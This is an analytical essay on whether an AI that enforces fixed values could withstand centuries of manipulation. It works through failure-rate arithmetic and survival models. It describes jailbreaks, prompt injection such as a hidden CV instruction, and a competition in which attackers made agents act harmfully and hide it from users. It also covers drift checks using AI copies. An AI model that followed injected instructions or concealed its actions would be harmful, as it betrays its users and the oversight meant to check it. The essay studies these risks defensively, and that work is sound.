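# Could an AI That Enforces Fixed Values Withstand Centuries of Manipulation? The Arithmetic of Small Failure Rates

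## What a value-enforcing AI is and why repeated manipulation threatens it

A value-enforcing AI is an AI system, or an institution that many AI systems run together, whose task is to keep a society to a chosen set of values. Nobody has built one. The idea comes from research on the long-term future, particularly on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) would let one generation settle the values of all later generations. Researchers call that outcome value lock-in. AGI here means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

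The philosopher William MacAskill describes how such an AI could work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). In his scenario, one country, company or alliance dominates the world militarily and wants to hold everyone to a constitution permanently. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. It then puts the AGI in charge of the state, or builds every military and police robot to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes. It stores copies of the AGI's weights (the numbers that make up a trained neural network) in several places, and periodically reloads the original to check that the working copies have not deviated from it. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in a similar way.

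Human regimes with ambitions like these have tended to fall. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022; full document published by Forethought, 2023) makes the longest argument that an AI-run institution could do better. Hitler's thousand-year Reich, one of its examples, lasted twelve years before it lost a war. Other regimes changed course when a leader died, when a new technology favoured new values, or when the army sided with a rebellion. An AGI does not age, and loyal copies of it could fill every post that a disloyal general might otherwise hold. Such a regime would depend on the AI's loyalty instead of people's, and someone who could never raise an army may still be able to send the AI a message.

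### What counts as lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues say global value lock-in has occurred when all powerful actors hold values from a small subset of the many they might previously have ended up with, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside that subset. The state counts as lock-in if it lasts for at least millions of years and substantially affects how good the long-run future is, even if an encounter with aliens eventually ends it. "Very unlikely" refers to the odds that an extremely well-informed observer would give, someone who had watched millions of civilisations like ours but still had to treat things like the weather as chance.

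An older definition of lock-in depends on whether anyone could still change the outcome. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, describes the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", and speaks of lock-in where key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". The EA Forum entry *Value lock-in* uses the term similarly, for when the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered". Finnveden and colleagues instead ask how likely the change is to happen.

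Proponents of the probabilistic definition of lock-in prefer it because the alternative requires deciding who has which options, which is unclear when an entity was designed to dislike certain changes. MacAskill similarly objects that in some central cases of lock-in, the people in power could change their minds and reshape society but never do. The probabilistic definition also has drawbacks, which its proponents admit. It groups a rash decision to freeze today's best guess with a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind. It also doesn't draw a sharp line between lock-in and ordinary historical influence.

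The definition of lock-in matters when considering manipulation. Suppose a sufficiently clever person could talk an AI out of its values. If lock-in means that change is nearly impossible, one might say that this AI has locked in nothing. If lock-in means that change is very improbable, the mere possibility of persuading the AI does little to settle whether its values are locked in, and one has to estimate how often somebody will succeed.

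### Three claims and how sure their authors are

*AGI and Lock-In* bases its case on three claims about what would be feasible if AGI were developed. It mostly leaves aside whether anyone would want to build such an institution.

The first is that a civilisation could preserve very detailed specifications of its values far into the future without losing any information. Writing already makes this partly possible. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) attributes the long lives of some religions and political institutions partly to people's ability to store and copy scriptures and constitutions unchanged. But a text doesn't cover every case, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology has raised. A stored mind, whether an emulated human brain or an AGI that had spent a long time learning what its founders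 meant, could answer.

The second claim is that, with enough investment, people could build AGI-based institutions that would be highly likely to pursue such values competently and faithfully until something external stopped them or the values required them to stop. The third is that if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

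The Forethought text calls its arguments for storage and defence solid, but calls faithful pursuit "somewhat less certain". Faithful pursuit first requires somebody to build an AGI with the intended values, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. The text suggests that enough time and effort would probably solve this, partly because lock-in needs only a simple version of the problem. Human-level AI would suffice, and a dominant institution could ban rival systems, so its own could be slow and expensive. The AGI must then keep its values while it learns about a changing world. The text reports no particular credible objection to total stability, but it also has no arguments that identify and exclude every possible source of drift. It concludes that an institution could "more likely than not" use resets, voting among copies and supervision to practically eliminate the internal sources of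 drift it wanted to remove.

Their confidence also varies with the time span. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could stay stable that long by stagnating completely. For a trillion years, leaving aliens aside, they still think stability is more likely than not to be possible, and they give at least a 20% chance that it is feasible.

Manipulation does not fit neatly under either the second claim or the third. It comes from outside, so it is not quite internal drift, but it works through the AI's own reasoning, so military dominance does not obviously stop it. The paper considers it possible, though unlikely, that an AI's stability would depend on what information it meets, in which case the institution might have to keep certain ideas from spreading. It also names cybersecurity as the main uncertainty about defence. Neither point comes with an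 estimate of how often an attempt would succeed.

### What error correction protects

There are good but limited grounds for confidence in storage. Computer memory occasionally flips a bit, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Digital error correction stores redundant information, in the simplest case several copies of each bit, and repairs any copy that disagrees with the majority.

Replying to a comment on the post by Finnveden and colleagues, Finnveden roughly estimated how much extra storage it would take to preserve data for a billion years. The estimate starts from a failure rate for ordinary memory of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per day, which gives a single unprotected bit about a 0.4% chance of lasting that long. Suppose instead that a system keeps three copies of each bit and resets all three to the majority value once a day. An error then persists only if two copies flip on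 the same day, which has a probability of about 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)². Over a billion years, that comes to roughly two chances in ten billion for each group of three, or a million or so errors in a petabyte. With five copies, three have to flip on the same day, and the whole petabyte survives intact with a probability of about 99.99%. Finnveden then adds five separate sites to guard against earthquakes and careless deletion, which brings the total to 25 petabytes of storage for each petabyte of data. That much redundancy is practical for a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers.

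The calculation multiplies small probabilities together, which is valid only if the failures are independent. As the paper notes, a meteor that hits a computer damages all the bits at once, so no encoding inside that computer will help.

Manipulation can also get past error correction. Error correction can ensure that the stored program is the original and that the hardware runs it properly, but according to the Forethought text, it does not protect against "unpredictable changes that arise from correct processing of data". For example, an AI that enforces a weapons ban might receive a report from a factory owner, written so cunningly that the AI classes a weapons plant as a fertiliser works. No bits have flipped, and four identical copies that process the report in the same way will all make the same mistake, so a majority vote will confirm it.

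Finnveden accepts that if an AGI kept its goals in a file separate from the rest of its thinking, the institution could preserve the goals by preserving the file. But human values appear to be spread over many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought, and if an AGI's are too, learning new things might sometimes shift them.

Even with a perfect values file, a civilisation could stop pursuing its goal, as a case that Wei Dai raised under the same post illustrates. A civilisation has locked in the goal of maximising pleasure, which it produces in some optimal physical form. One of its AIs comes across an argument for a new design that is supposedly twice as efficient. The argument is wrong, but it convinces the civilisation's AIs because they share a flaw in reasoning. The new design optimises for something else, so the civilisation no longer pursues its goal, even though the stated goal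 is unchanged. In Dai's story the AI finds the argument by accident, whereas a manipulator would search for one.

Finnveden broadly agreed, and replied that when civilisations want to keep thinking about their values, it remains an open question how reliable that thinking is. Finnveden's best guess was that a competent civilisation that aimed to get things right would probably succeed. Dai had also doubted that anyone could design a filter to catch all such reasoning. Finnveden suggested being "unreasonably conservative" and letting no AI do anything that resembled ethics or philosophy, but immediately added that this seemed like a bad idea. Dai was not satisfied, since new technologies often raise philosophical questions about how to use them safely. Dai's doubt can be taken further, because an AI that enforces anything has to hear cases, partly from people who want a particular verdict.

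### Three forms of manipulation

Today's language models are not value-enforcing AIs, but people constantly try to manipulate them. One method is the jailbreak, in which a user prompts the model directly and gets it to do something its developers trained it to refuse.

Prompt injection lets an attacker manipulate an AI agent without talking to it. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them against its user's wishes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications and a candidate whose CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it. The post compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a visitor's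 data as a command. Programmers learned to prevent SQL injection because databases can keep commands and data strictly apart. Current language models enforce no such boundary. They take in one stream of text and predict what comes next, so David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate prompt injection. The post advises that a language model may be a poor choice for a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. That is a serious concern for anyone planning an institution to last a million years, though a future enforcer might have a different design, and the argument would then have to be made again.

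The third form is sustained argument, in which the manipulator may use no formatting trick and simply keep talking. Researchers have begun to study how models respond. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), whose title states its conclusion, had one AI agent try to change another's response to a moral problem. Some instructions limited the persuader to facts and research, while others told it to work out what the other agent valued and present its own view as an expression of those values. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) instead let two instances of the same model talk for sixty messages with no task, and used surveys to examine how the conversation changed the model's outlook.

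Sustained argument is also the hardest of the three to classify, because sometimes the argument is good. Finnveden and colleagues say that whether a change counts as drift or as a proper response to new information depends on the goal. An institution might want to resist every influence except a few that it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. If its founders wanted it to respond to good arguments, then being persuaded by one is not a failure.

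### How small is small enough?

The argument so far and the arithmetic of small failure rates apply whether the enforced values are good or bad. The examples in *AGI and Lock-In* include a ban on weapons of mass destruction, a guarantee that civilisation makes its decisions democratically, and perpetual reverence for one religion. The paper suggests that it might be good to enshrine some basic human rights for a very long time, and that some stability may be necessary to stop bad values from taking hold permanently. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who trains an AGI to imitate him and fills the army, the police and the Politburo with copies. A weakness to manipulation would be a danger in a world that had enshrined human rights, but it might be the only hope in a world run by copies of Stalin.

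A manipulation attempt is any input, conversation or campaign meant to make the AI act against the values it enforces. An AI that gave way to one attempt in a million would look very steadfast next to any human official, but over a billion attempts at that rate, one should expect it to give way about a thousand times. How small must the chance of success per attempt be for the values to last for centuries, let alone millions of years?

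## Defining failure, counting attempts and computing the robustness required

The answer depends on what counts as a success and what counts as an attempt. Once both are defined, the calculation takes a few lines of algebra.

### A breach or a lasting compromise

A breach occurs when an attempt succeeds against one running copy of the AI and that copy acts against the values at least once. For example, if a million copies enforce a weapons ban, one of them might, after a long conversation, grant an export licence it should have refused. The other copies would still enforce the ban and might arrest the exporter soon afterwards. A lasting compromise is a failure after which the whole institution permanently stops enforcing the original values.

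A breach alone does not end lock-in, because lock-in concerns the values that powerful actors hold, and a single lapse need not change those. In Forethought's text, Finnveden and colleagues concede that the institution's AI systems "would not be absolutely flawless". But they argue that destabilising the whole institution would probably take a sequence of many actions with a clear potential for danger, and that the institution could adapt after every mistake it noticed. The chance that an attempt causes a lasting compromise is therefore the chance of a breach multiplied by the chance that the breach spreads. If an AI gives way to one attempt in a million, and one breach in a million spreads, the institution falls to one attempt in a trillion.

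The chance of spreading may not be that small. Part of Forethought's case for stability is that a loyal AI's mistakes are accidents, so they are never designed to bring the institution down. But when a copy is under a manipulator's influence, the manipulator chooses the mistake. The spread also depends on which copy gives way. Forethought speculates that an institution with very complex goals would interpret them centrally and check that its other systems intended to do what the centre wanted. The central interpreter would then be a single point of failure. Someone who persuaded it could get every loyal customs inspector to let a certain kind of shipment through, rather than getting one shipment past one inspector. The institution could counteract this by having several interpreters settle their disagreements before anyone acted on the result.

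Lapses also do more damage to some values than to others. An institution that maintains reverence for a religion can survive a disrespectful clerk, but a ban on weapons that could bring down civilisation might not survive one bad decision that puts such a weapon in the wrong hands.

The institution might also be compromised temporarily, for example by enforcing the wrong values for forty years until somebody reloads the original AI. Under the definition above, this is not a lasting compromise, though people who lived through those forty years might still consider it a failure. Anyone who cares most about that outcome can define it as the failure and run the same calculation.

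### When the AI changes its mind for a good reason

Suppose an astronomer tells the AI that a comet will hit the Earth in twenty years and that only a nuclear explosion can deflect it. The evidence is good, and the AI allows one nuclear device. Has the astronomer manipulated the AI?

That depends on the founders' goal, but Forethought's text gives three reasons to suspect that an AI's values have drifted, and each suggests a way to check.

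The clearest sign of failure is a direct contradiction of what the founders wrote. If they wrote that nobody may build a nuclear device for any purpose, and the AI allows one, any sensible listener can tell that it has departed from their values, however strong the astronomer's case.

Where the founders were less explicit, the institution can consult a copy of the AI that has not heard the argument, giving it a short, accurate summary of what the better-informed AI now wants. If the copy is confident that the better-informed AI has broken a rule the copy never wanted broken, that suggests drift. The copy might accept "Allow one device, under guard, to stop a comet" but would probably reject "Let the astronomer's government keep four hundred warheads in orbit indefinitely." The institution could also use limited AI systems to look for accurate summaries that would make the less-informed copy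 object, or let that copy question the better-informed one about its reasoning.

The remaining reason to suspect a verdict is that it depends on something the AI itself considers irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments. To check for this, the institution starts many copies of the original AI, gives each a different summary with the evidence in a different order, and compares their decisions. If, for example, the copies that first hear about the comet say yes and those that first hear about the astronomer's debts to an arms manufacturer say no, something besides the merits is affecting the decision.

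A search for summaries that provoke an objection will turn up the conclusions that sound most outrageous, and a correct but surprising conclusion may sound outrageous to someone who has not followed the reasoning. Some justified changes of mind will therefore look like drift. Varying the order of the evidence may instead miss real drift, because copies that share a flaw in reasoning may accept a bad argument in any order. Wei Dai's story of the civilisation that adopted the wrong design for producing pleasure is an example.

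When a check fails and nobody can resolve the disagreement, an institution sufficiently afraid of drift can stop thinking about the matter. Forethought's text suggests that it could choose an option that is "suboptimal but definitely non-catastrophic", and build weak AI systems to recognise the troublesome argument and avoid it in future. Such an option may be hard to find if a comet is on the way. The policy would protect the AI from manipulators but also shut out people who were right.

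The founders therefore have to decide in advance which routes of change they accept. If they accept none, even adopting a correct new view counts as a failure. Forethought's text also raises the possibility that all institutions willing to pursue philosophy far enough would converge on similar behaviour, perhaps because there are moral facts to discover. Such an institution might lose its founders' more peculiar values without being manipulated. The calculation below counts only changes the founders did not authorise as failures.

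### What counts as one attempt

An attempt can be defined as a message, a conversation or a months-long campaign, as long as the probability of success and the number of attempts use the same definition. If each message has an independent one-in-a-trillion chance of success, a campaign of 10,000 messages has about a one-in-a-hundred-million chance.

In a sustained argument, the fortieth message may work only because of the thirty-nine before it, so the conversation is a more natural unit than the message. In prompt injection, an attacker might hide one instruction on a web page that ten thousand agents read. That is one attempt if we count the attacker's efforts, and ten thousand if we count the occasions on which a copy could fail. The failure probability must match the count, so it is the chance that at least one of the ten thousand agents fails if we count efforts, and the chance that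 a single agent fails if we count readings.

Confusing the units can change the result a good deal, even in a well-documented experiment. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people tried to plant instructions that would make AI agents do something harmful and, in most scenarios, hide it from their users. In each "chat", a participant tried an attack and saw the agent's response. A participant who thought an attack had worked could submit it for an automated system to judge. After removing duplicates, the organisers had 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successful attacks.

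The success rate was therefore 3.2% per chat, or 12.8% per submission. Applying the rate per submission to the number of chats would give about 34,700 successes, four times the real number. The rates differ because participants chose what to submit after seeing the agent's response, so the submissions were not a random sample of the chats. A rate per campaign would be different again, and we can't calculate it from these totals, particularly as Dziemian and colleagues note that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

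### How many attempts there might be

Nobody knows how often people would try to manipulate a value-enforcing AI, but the use of today's chatbots gives a sense of scale. In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day. It had over 700 million weekly users at the time, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, or about 3.6 messages a day per user. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. At the same rate, they would send about 4.3 billion messages a day.

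The true figure is probably higher. In 2026, OpenAI found that people who had signed up six months earlier were sending 50% more messages a day than when they started. Other companies' software also calls the models directly, and OpenAI put that traffic at more than 15 billion tokens (fragments of words a model reads and writes) per minute. The number of requests this represents depends on their length. It would be about 22 billion a day at a thousand tokens per request, but about 220 million at a hundred thousand, which is possible when an agent reads long documents.

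Most of this traffic has nothing to do with manipulation. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) classed about 110,000 of 2.2 million conversations from public collections, or 5%, as successful or unsuccessful jailbreaks. This is only a rough guide to how often people try to jailbreak a model, because the classification relied on automatic scores for toxic language and counted any conversation in which the user's side scored as toxic. It could therefore include angry customers and would miss polite manipulators. A small part of the material also came from events at the hacker conference DEF CON, where more people than usual were looking for weaknesses.

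Creo and colleagues counted conversations, so taking 5% of the 4.3 billion daily messages would also confuse units. If the average conversation contained ten messages, there would be 430 million conversations a day, and 5% of those would be 21.5 million.

A value-enforcing AI might face far fewer attempts if it heard only constitutional disputes, perhaps a few thousand a year, from parties who had already been through lower courts. It might face more under the most intrusive arrangement that Forethought's text considers, short of replacing the population, in which a loyal AGI watches each person constantly. If each of eight billion people tried to manipulate their watcher once a year, there would be 22 million attempts a day. AIs could make attempts too, and according to the text they would outnumber people by default. A million disloyal agents making one attempt a minute would produce 1.4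 billion a day, although a dominant institution would try hard to stop anyone from running them.

A million attempts a day is a reasonable assumption. It equals 0.04% of ChatGPT's daily messages in July 2025, and it is low for an AI that everyone can talk to. Over 300 years, it adds up to about 110 billion attempts.

### From one attempt to many

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, *N* the number of attempts, and *S* the chance that none of them has succeeded by the end. The simplest model assumes that every attempt has the same chance and that the outcomes are independent. Real attempts satisfy neither assumption, but the simple model is the place to start. The AI resists one attempt with probability 1 − *p*, two with probability (1 − *p*)², and all of them with probability

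*S* = (1 − *p*)^*N*

Taking logarithms gives ln *S* = *N* ln(1 − *p*). When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*S* ≈ e^(−*pN*)

where e is about 2.718. The approximation is very good. For a thousand attempts with a one-in-a-thousand chance each, the exact formula gives a survival probability of 36.77% and the approximation gives 36.79%.

AI developers already use a more general version of this formula. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give each query its own probability *p*ᵢ of producing an unwanted behaviour. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is then 1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ), where ∏ means multiplying together the terms for all the queries. If all the probabilities are equal, this is 1 − *S*. Jones and colleagues warn that a rare failure may not appear until after release, because developers typically test a model on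 hundreds or thousands of queries beforehand, whereas the public sends billions a day.

The meaning of *p* depends partly on whether the AI's responses are random. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail many times and then work. Jones and colleagues found that many queries had a small chance of producing the unwanted behaviour, including jailbreak attempts that the model nearly always refused. If an enforcing AI had no randomness and started each conversation in the same state, any given input would either always work or never work, and *p* would be the share of the inputs people tried that worked.

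Suppose each attempt to manipulate an AI has a one-in-a-billion chance of succeeding. After a billion attempts, *pN* is 1 and the survival probability is e⁻¹, or about 37%. After ten billion attempts, it is e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000.

Multiplying *p* by *N* gives the average number of successful attempts, but people often use it as the chance of failure instead of calculating the exponential. Here that would suggest a 100% chance of failure after a billion attempts and a 1,000% chance after ten billion. When the average is one, there is a 37% chance of no successful attempts, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. The product is close to the true chance of failure only when it is small. If *pN* is 0.1, the true chance is 9.5%, and if it is 0.01, the two figures are almost identical.

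Turning the formula round gives the largest *p* that the founders can accept:

*p* ≤ −ln(*S*) / *N*

The value of −ln(*S*) is 0.105 for a 90% chance of survival and 0.01005 for a 99% chance. When *S* is high, −ln(*S*) is roughly the total risk of failure that the founders will tolerate, so the formula divides that risk equally among all the attempts. The table applies the formula to several numbers of attempts.

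| Attempts (*N*) | One way to reach that number | Largest *p* for 50% survival | For 90% survival | For 99% survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | Ten campaigns a year for 300 years | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁹ | A million a day for 2.7 years | 6.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1.1 × 10¹¹ | A million a day for 300 years | 6.3 × 10⁻¹² | 9.6 × 10⁻¹³ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | A billion a day for 300 years | 6.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 9.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
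| 3.7 × 10¹⁴ | A million a day for a million years | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 3.7 × 10¹⁷ | A billion a day for a million years | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 2.8 × 10⁻²⁰ |

With ten times as many attempts, *p* must be ten times smaller to keep the same chance of survival. Raising that chance from 90% to 99% also requires a *p* about ten times smaller. If a founder plans for a 99% chance of survival but underestimates the number of attempts tenfold, the actual chance is about 90%.

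### Surviving for 300 years

Founders who expect a million attempts a day and want a 90% chance that the AI lasts 300 years need a *p* of at most 9.6 × 10⁻¹³, or about one in a trillion. Based on Finnveden's failure rate for computer memory, the AI would have to be about fifteen times less likely to give way in a conversation than an unprotected bit is to flip in a day.

One can also express the requirement as a hazard rate, the chance of failure per year given that no failure has happened yet. If the rate is constant, it equals −ln(*S*) divided by the number of years. For a 90% chance of lasting 300 years, that is 0.105 / 300, or about 0.035% a year. Multiplying *p* by the number of attempts per year gives the same figure. To be 90% sure of lasting 300 years, an institution with a constant hazard rate therefore needs an average life of about 2,850 years.

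The permitted hazard rate depends only on the period and the desired chance of survival, so it is the same whether one counts messages or campaigns. Suppose that ten large campaigns make all 365 million attempts in a year. Each campaign may then have a one-in-28,000 chance of success. This is as strict as allowing each attempt a one-in-a-trillion chance, because each campaign contains more than 36 million attempts.

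If a single breach counts as failure, each copy can have at most a one-in-a-trillion chance of giving way in any attempt. If only a lasting compromise counts, and one breach in a million leads to one, each copy can give way in about one attempt in a million. The institution would then have a breach nearly every day, or about 105,000 over the 300 years, and still have a 90% chance of avoiding a lasting compromise. The robustness the AI needs therefore depends heavily on how well the institution contains breaches.

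### A million years, and the difference between "eventually" and "soon"

Under Finnveden and colleagues' definition, lock-in has to last at least millions of years. For a 90% chance of lasting even one million years, with a million attempts a day, *p* can be at most 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁶, which gives a yearly hazard rate of about one in 9.5 million. Forethought's text cites Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a one-in-10,000 chance of causing human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse this century, or about one in a million per year. Manipulation would have to be roughly ten times less likely to end the institution in a given year than natural disasters are to cause either outcome.

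An institution that only just meets the 300-year standard falls far short of this. With a constant hazard rate of 0.035% a year, it has a 35% chance of lasting 3,000 years, a 3% chance of lasting 10,000, and about a 3 × 10⁻¹⁵³ chance of lasting a million. To last that long, it would have to lower its hazard rate over time.

If *p* stays above zero and never changes, the survival probability approaches zero as attempts accumulate, so the AI is nearly certain to fail eventually. How soon depends on *p* and the rate of attempts, since the average wait for the first successful attempt is 1/*p* attempts. At a million attempts a day, an AI with a *p* of 10⁻⁹ lasts 2.7 years on average and has a 31% chance of failing in the first year. With a *p* of 10⁻¹², the average is about 2,700 years, and with 10⁻¹⁵ it is 2.7 million years.

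At a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁸ per attempt, the average wait for a failure is 2.7 billion years. The Sun will probably have killed all plants and animals on Earth before then, since Forethought's text puts the end of complex life one to two billion years from now. An AI with this failure rate would be certain to fail eventually if the attempts continued forever, but it would have a 99.96% chance of getting through the first million years.

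## When attempts differ or depend on one another

The formula *S* = (1 − *p*)^*N* assumes that every manipulation attempt has the same probability *p* of succeeding, independent of the others. In reality, some manipulators are far more skilled than others, nobody knows exactly how weak the AI is, and people copy and improve on earlier attempts. These complications affect the result in very different ways.

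### Attempts of unequal skill

If *p* is drawn afresh for each attempt, the chance that every attempt fails depends only on the average of *p*. Suppose one attempt in a million comes from an expert whose chance of causing a breach is one in a million, and the rest come from people who have no chance. An attempt picked at random then succeeds with probability 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or one in a trillion. If each attempt is a fresh draw from this mixture, the chance that all *N* attempts fail is (1 − 10⁻¹²)^*N*, the same as if everybody had a one-in-a-trillion chance.

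That average can be hard to measure because a trial of 100,000 attempts from this mixture has a 90% chance of including no expert. A few participants dominated Dziemian and colleagues' competition, which suggests that such lopsided mixtures are realistic.

### A fixed weakness of unknown size

Now suppose the uncertainty is about the AI. Training has left it with a particular vulnerability θ (theta), the chance that a typical attempt causes a breach, and θ stays the same however many people try. The founders don't know θ, so they have to spread their belief over its possible values. The chance of survival is the average over those values, written E:

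*S* = E[(1 − θ)^*N*]

By Jensen's inequality, this is never lower than the result of putting the average θ into the original formula. The curve (1 − θ)^*N* drops steeply when θ is near zero and then flattens, so a θ below the average raises the chance of survival more than a θ equally far above the average lowers it.

The difference can be large. Take the AI whose *p* of 9.6 × 10⁻¹³ gives it a 90% chance of lasting 300 years but practically no chance of lasting a million. Suppose the founders got this *p* by averaging two equally likely possibilities, that θ is twice this *p* or that nobody can manipulate the AI at all. The chance of lasting 300 years rises only to 90.5%, but the chance of lasting a million years rises to 50%, because an AI that nobody can manipulate survives any number of attempts.

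If π is the probability that the AI is unbreakable, then

*S* = π + (1 − π) × (the chance of survival if it is breakable)

As attempts accumulate, the second term shrinks towards zero and *S* levels off at π. Founders who want a 90% chance of surviving unlimited attempts must therefore be at least 90% sure that their AI is unbreakable. For a limited period, a θ far below 1/*N* is as good as zero.

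### The Beta model

To go further, one needs a distribution for θ. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the Beta distribution, a standard choice for an unknown probability. Its density is

θ^(α−1) (1 − θ)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The average θ is α/(α + β), and the smaller α is, the more of the probability lies close to zero.

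To get the chance of survival, multiply this density by (1 − θ)^*N* and integrate over θ from 0 to 1. The extra factor only raises the exponent of (1 − θ) from β − 1 to β + *N* − 1, so the integral is another B constant:

*S* = B(α, β + *N*) / B(α, β) = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + *N*) / Γ(α + β + *N*)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. When *N* is large, the last ratio is close to *N*^(−α), which gives

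*S* ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · *N*^(−α)

As a check, setting α = β = 1 makes every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely, and the exact formula reduces to 1/(*N* + 1).

The chance of survival declines as a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies it by the same factor, 10^(−α). Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in simulations, though these values do not describe a particular AI. They give an average θ of 9.1%, which makes this a very weak system. The constant Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is about 1.69, and each tenfold increase in attempts leaves about 40% of the previous chance of survival. That chance is 26% after a hundred attempts, 11% after a thousand, 4% after ten thousand, and 1.69 × 10⁻³·⁶, or about 0.04%, after a billion.

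If every attempt had an independent 9.1% chance of success instead, the probability of survival would fall to 0.007% after a hundred attempts. After a billion, it would have about 41 million zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. Feng and colleagues obtain this much faster decline when each attempt is aimed at a newly drawn target, because survival then depends only on the average chance of success, α/(α + β).

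The probability of survival declines slowly in the Beta model because weaker AIs tend to fail first. An AI that has resisted a billion attempts is almost certainly a strong one. The estimated chance that the next attempt succeeds falls to α/(α + β + *N*), or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, even though the AI itself hasn't become any stronger.

Feng and colleagues tested the model on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection for safety testing. They used two language models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), three automated attackers and two automated judges, for twelve combinations in all. Each request is a separate target with its own θ, and a successful attempt counts as a breach. They made 10,000 attempts per request, so they knew what share of the requests would succeed within 1,000 attempts. They tried to predict that share from 100 attempts per request.

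The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, against 12.04 for a baseline that treats the success rate in the first 100 attempts as the true θ. The baseline assumes that a request that fails 100 times will never succeed, so it predicts too few later successes. In one combination, 92.6% of requests succeeded within 1,000 attempts, where the baseline predicted 77.2% and the Beta method 89.4%. The Beta distribution passed a test of fit in nine of the twelve combinations, and when it erred, it tended to underestimate the attackers' success.

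A slow decline doesn't by itself give founders the high chance of survival they want. At the 110 billion attempts of the 300-year case, the example with α = 0.4 has a 0.0065% chance of survival. With β still at 4, reaching 90% would take an α of about 0.0044, but the lowest value in the fits that passed was 0.15. The AI could have that 90% chance even though the average θ would be about one in 900, because nearly all the probability would lie at values of θ too small to matter. When θ is fixed but unknown, founders need to know how likely it is to be below about one in a trillion, and they can learn very little about that from the average.

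### How exponential declines add up to a power law

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examines why power laws appear in such data. It reanalyses earlier jailbreak experiments on versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3, along with experiments in which small models repeatedly attempted mathematics problems. For each target, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the original formula predicts, but the average of that chance over all targets usually fell as a power law.

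A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose half the targets have a θ of one in ten, a quarter have one in a hundred, an eighth one in a thousand, and so on. Nearly all of the easiest group are broken within a few dozen attempts. The next group takes several hundred attempts, and the one after that several thousand. About 33% of all targets are still unbroken after 100 attempts, 16% after 1,000 and 8% after 10,000. The number of unbroken targets in each group shrinks exponentially, but every tenfold increase in attempts only halves the total across all groups, which is a power law with an exponent of about 0.3.

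Schaeffer and colleagues prove that for large *N* the average follows a power law with exponent *b* if the density of θ near zero is proportional to θ^(*b*−1). Under mild conditions, a power law in the average also implies a density of that shape. The Beta distribution has this shape, with *b* = α. The density for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model lacked it. Every prompt succeeded against that model within the available number of attempts, so there were no very hard targets, and the share of unbroken targets fell faster than any power law.

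Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the reserve of hard targets comes partly from how people build benchmarks, since designers want problems with a wide spread of difficulty. They add that researchers may also pay more attention to results that form a neat power law. Neither explanation gives a reason to expect the same spread in an AI that enforces a constitution.

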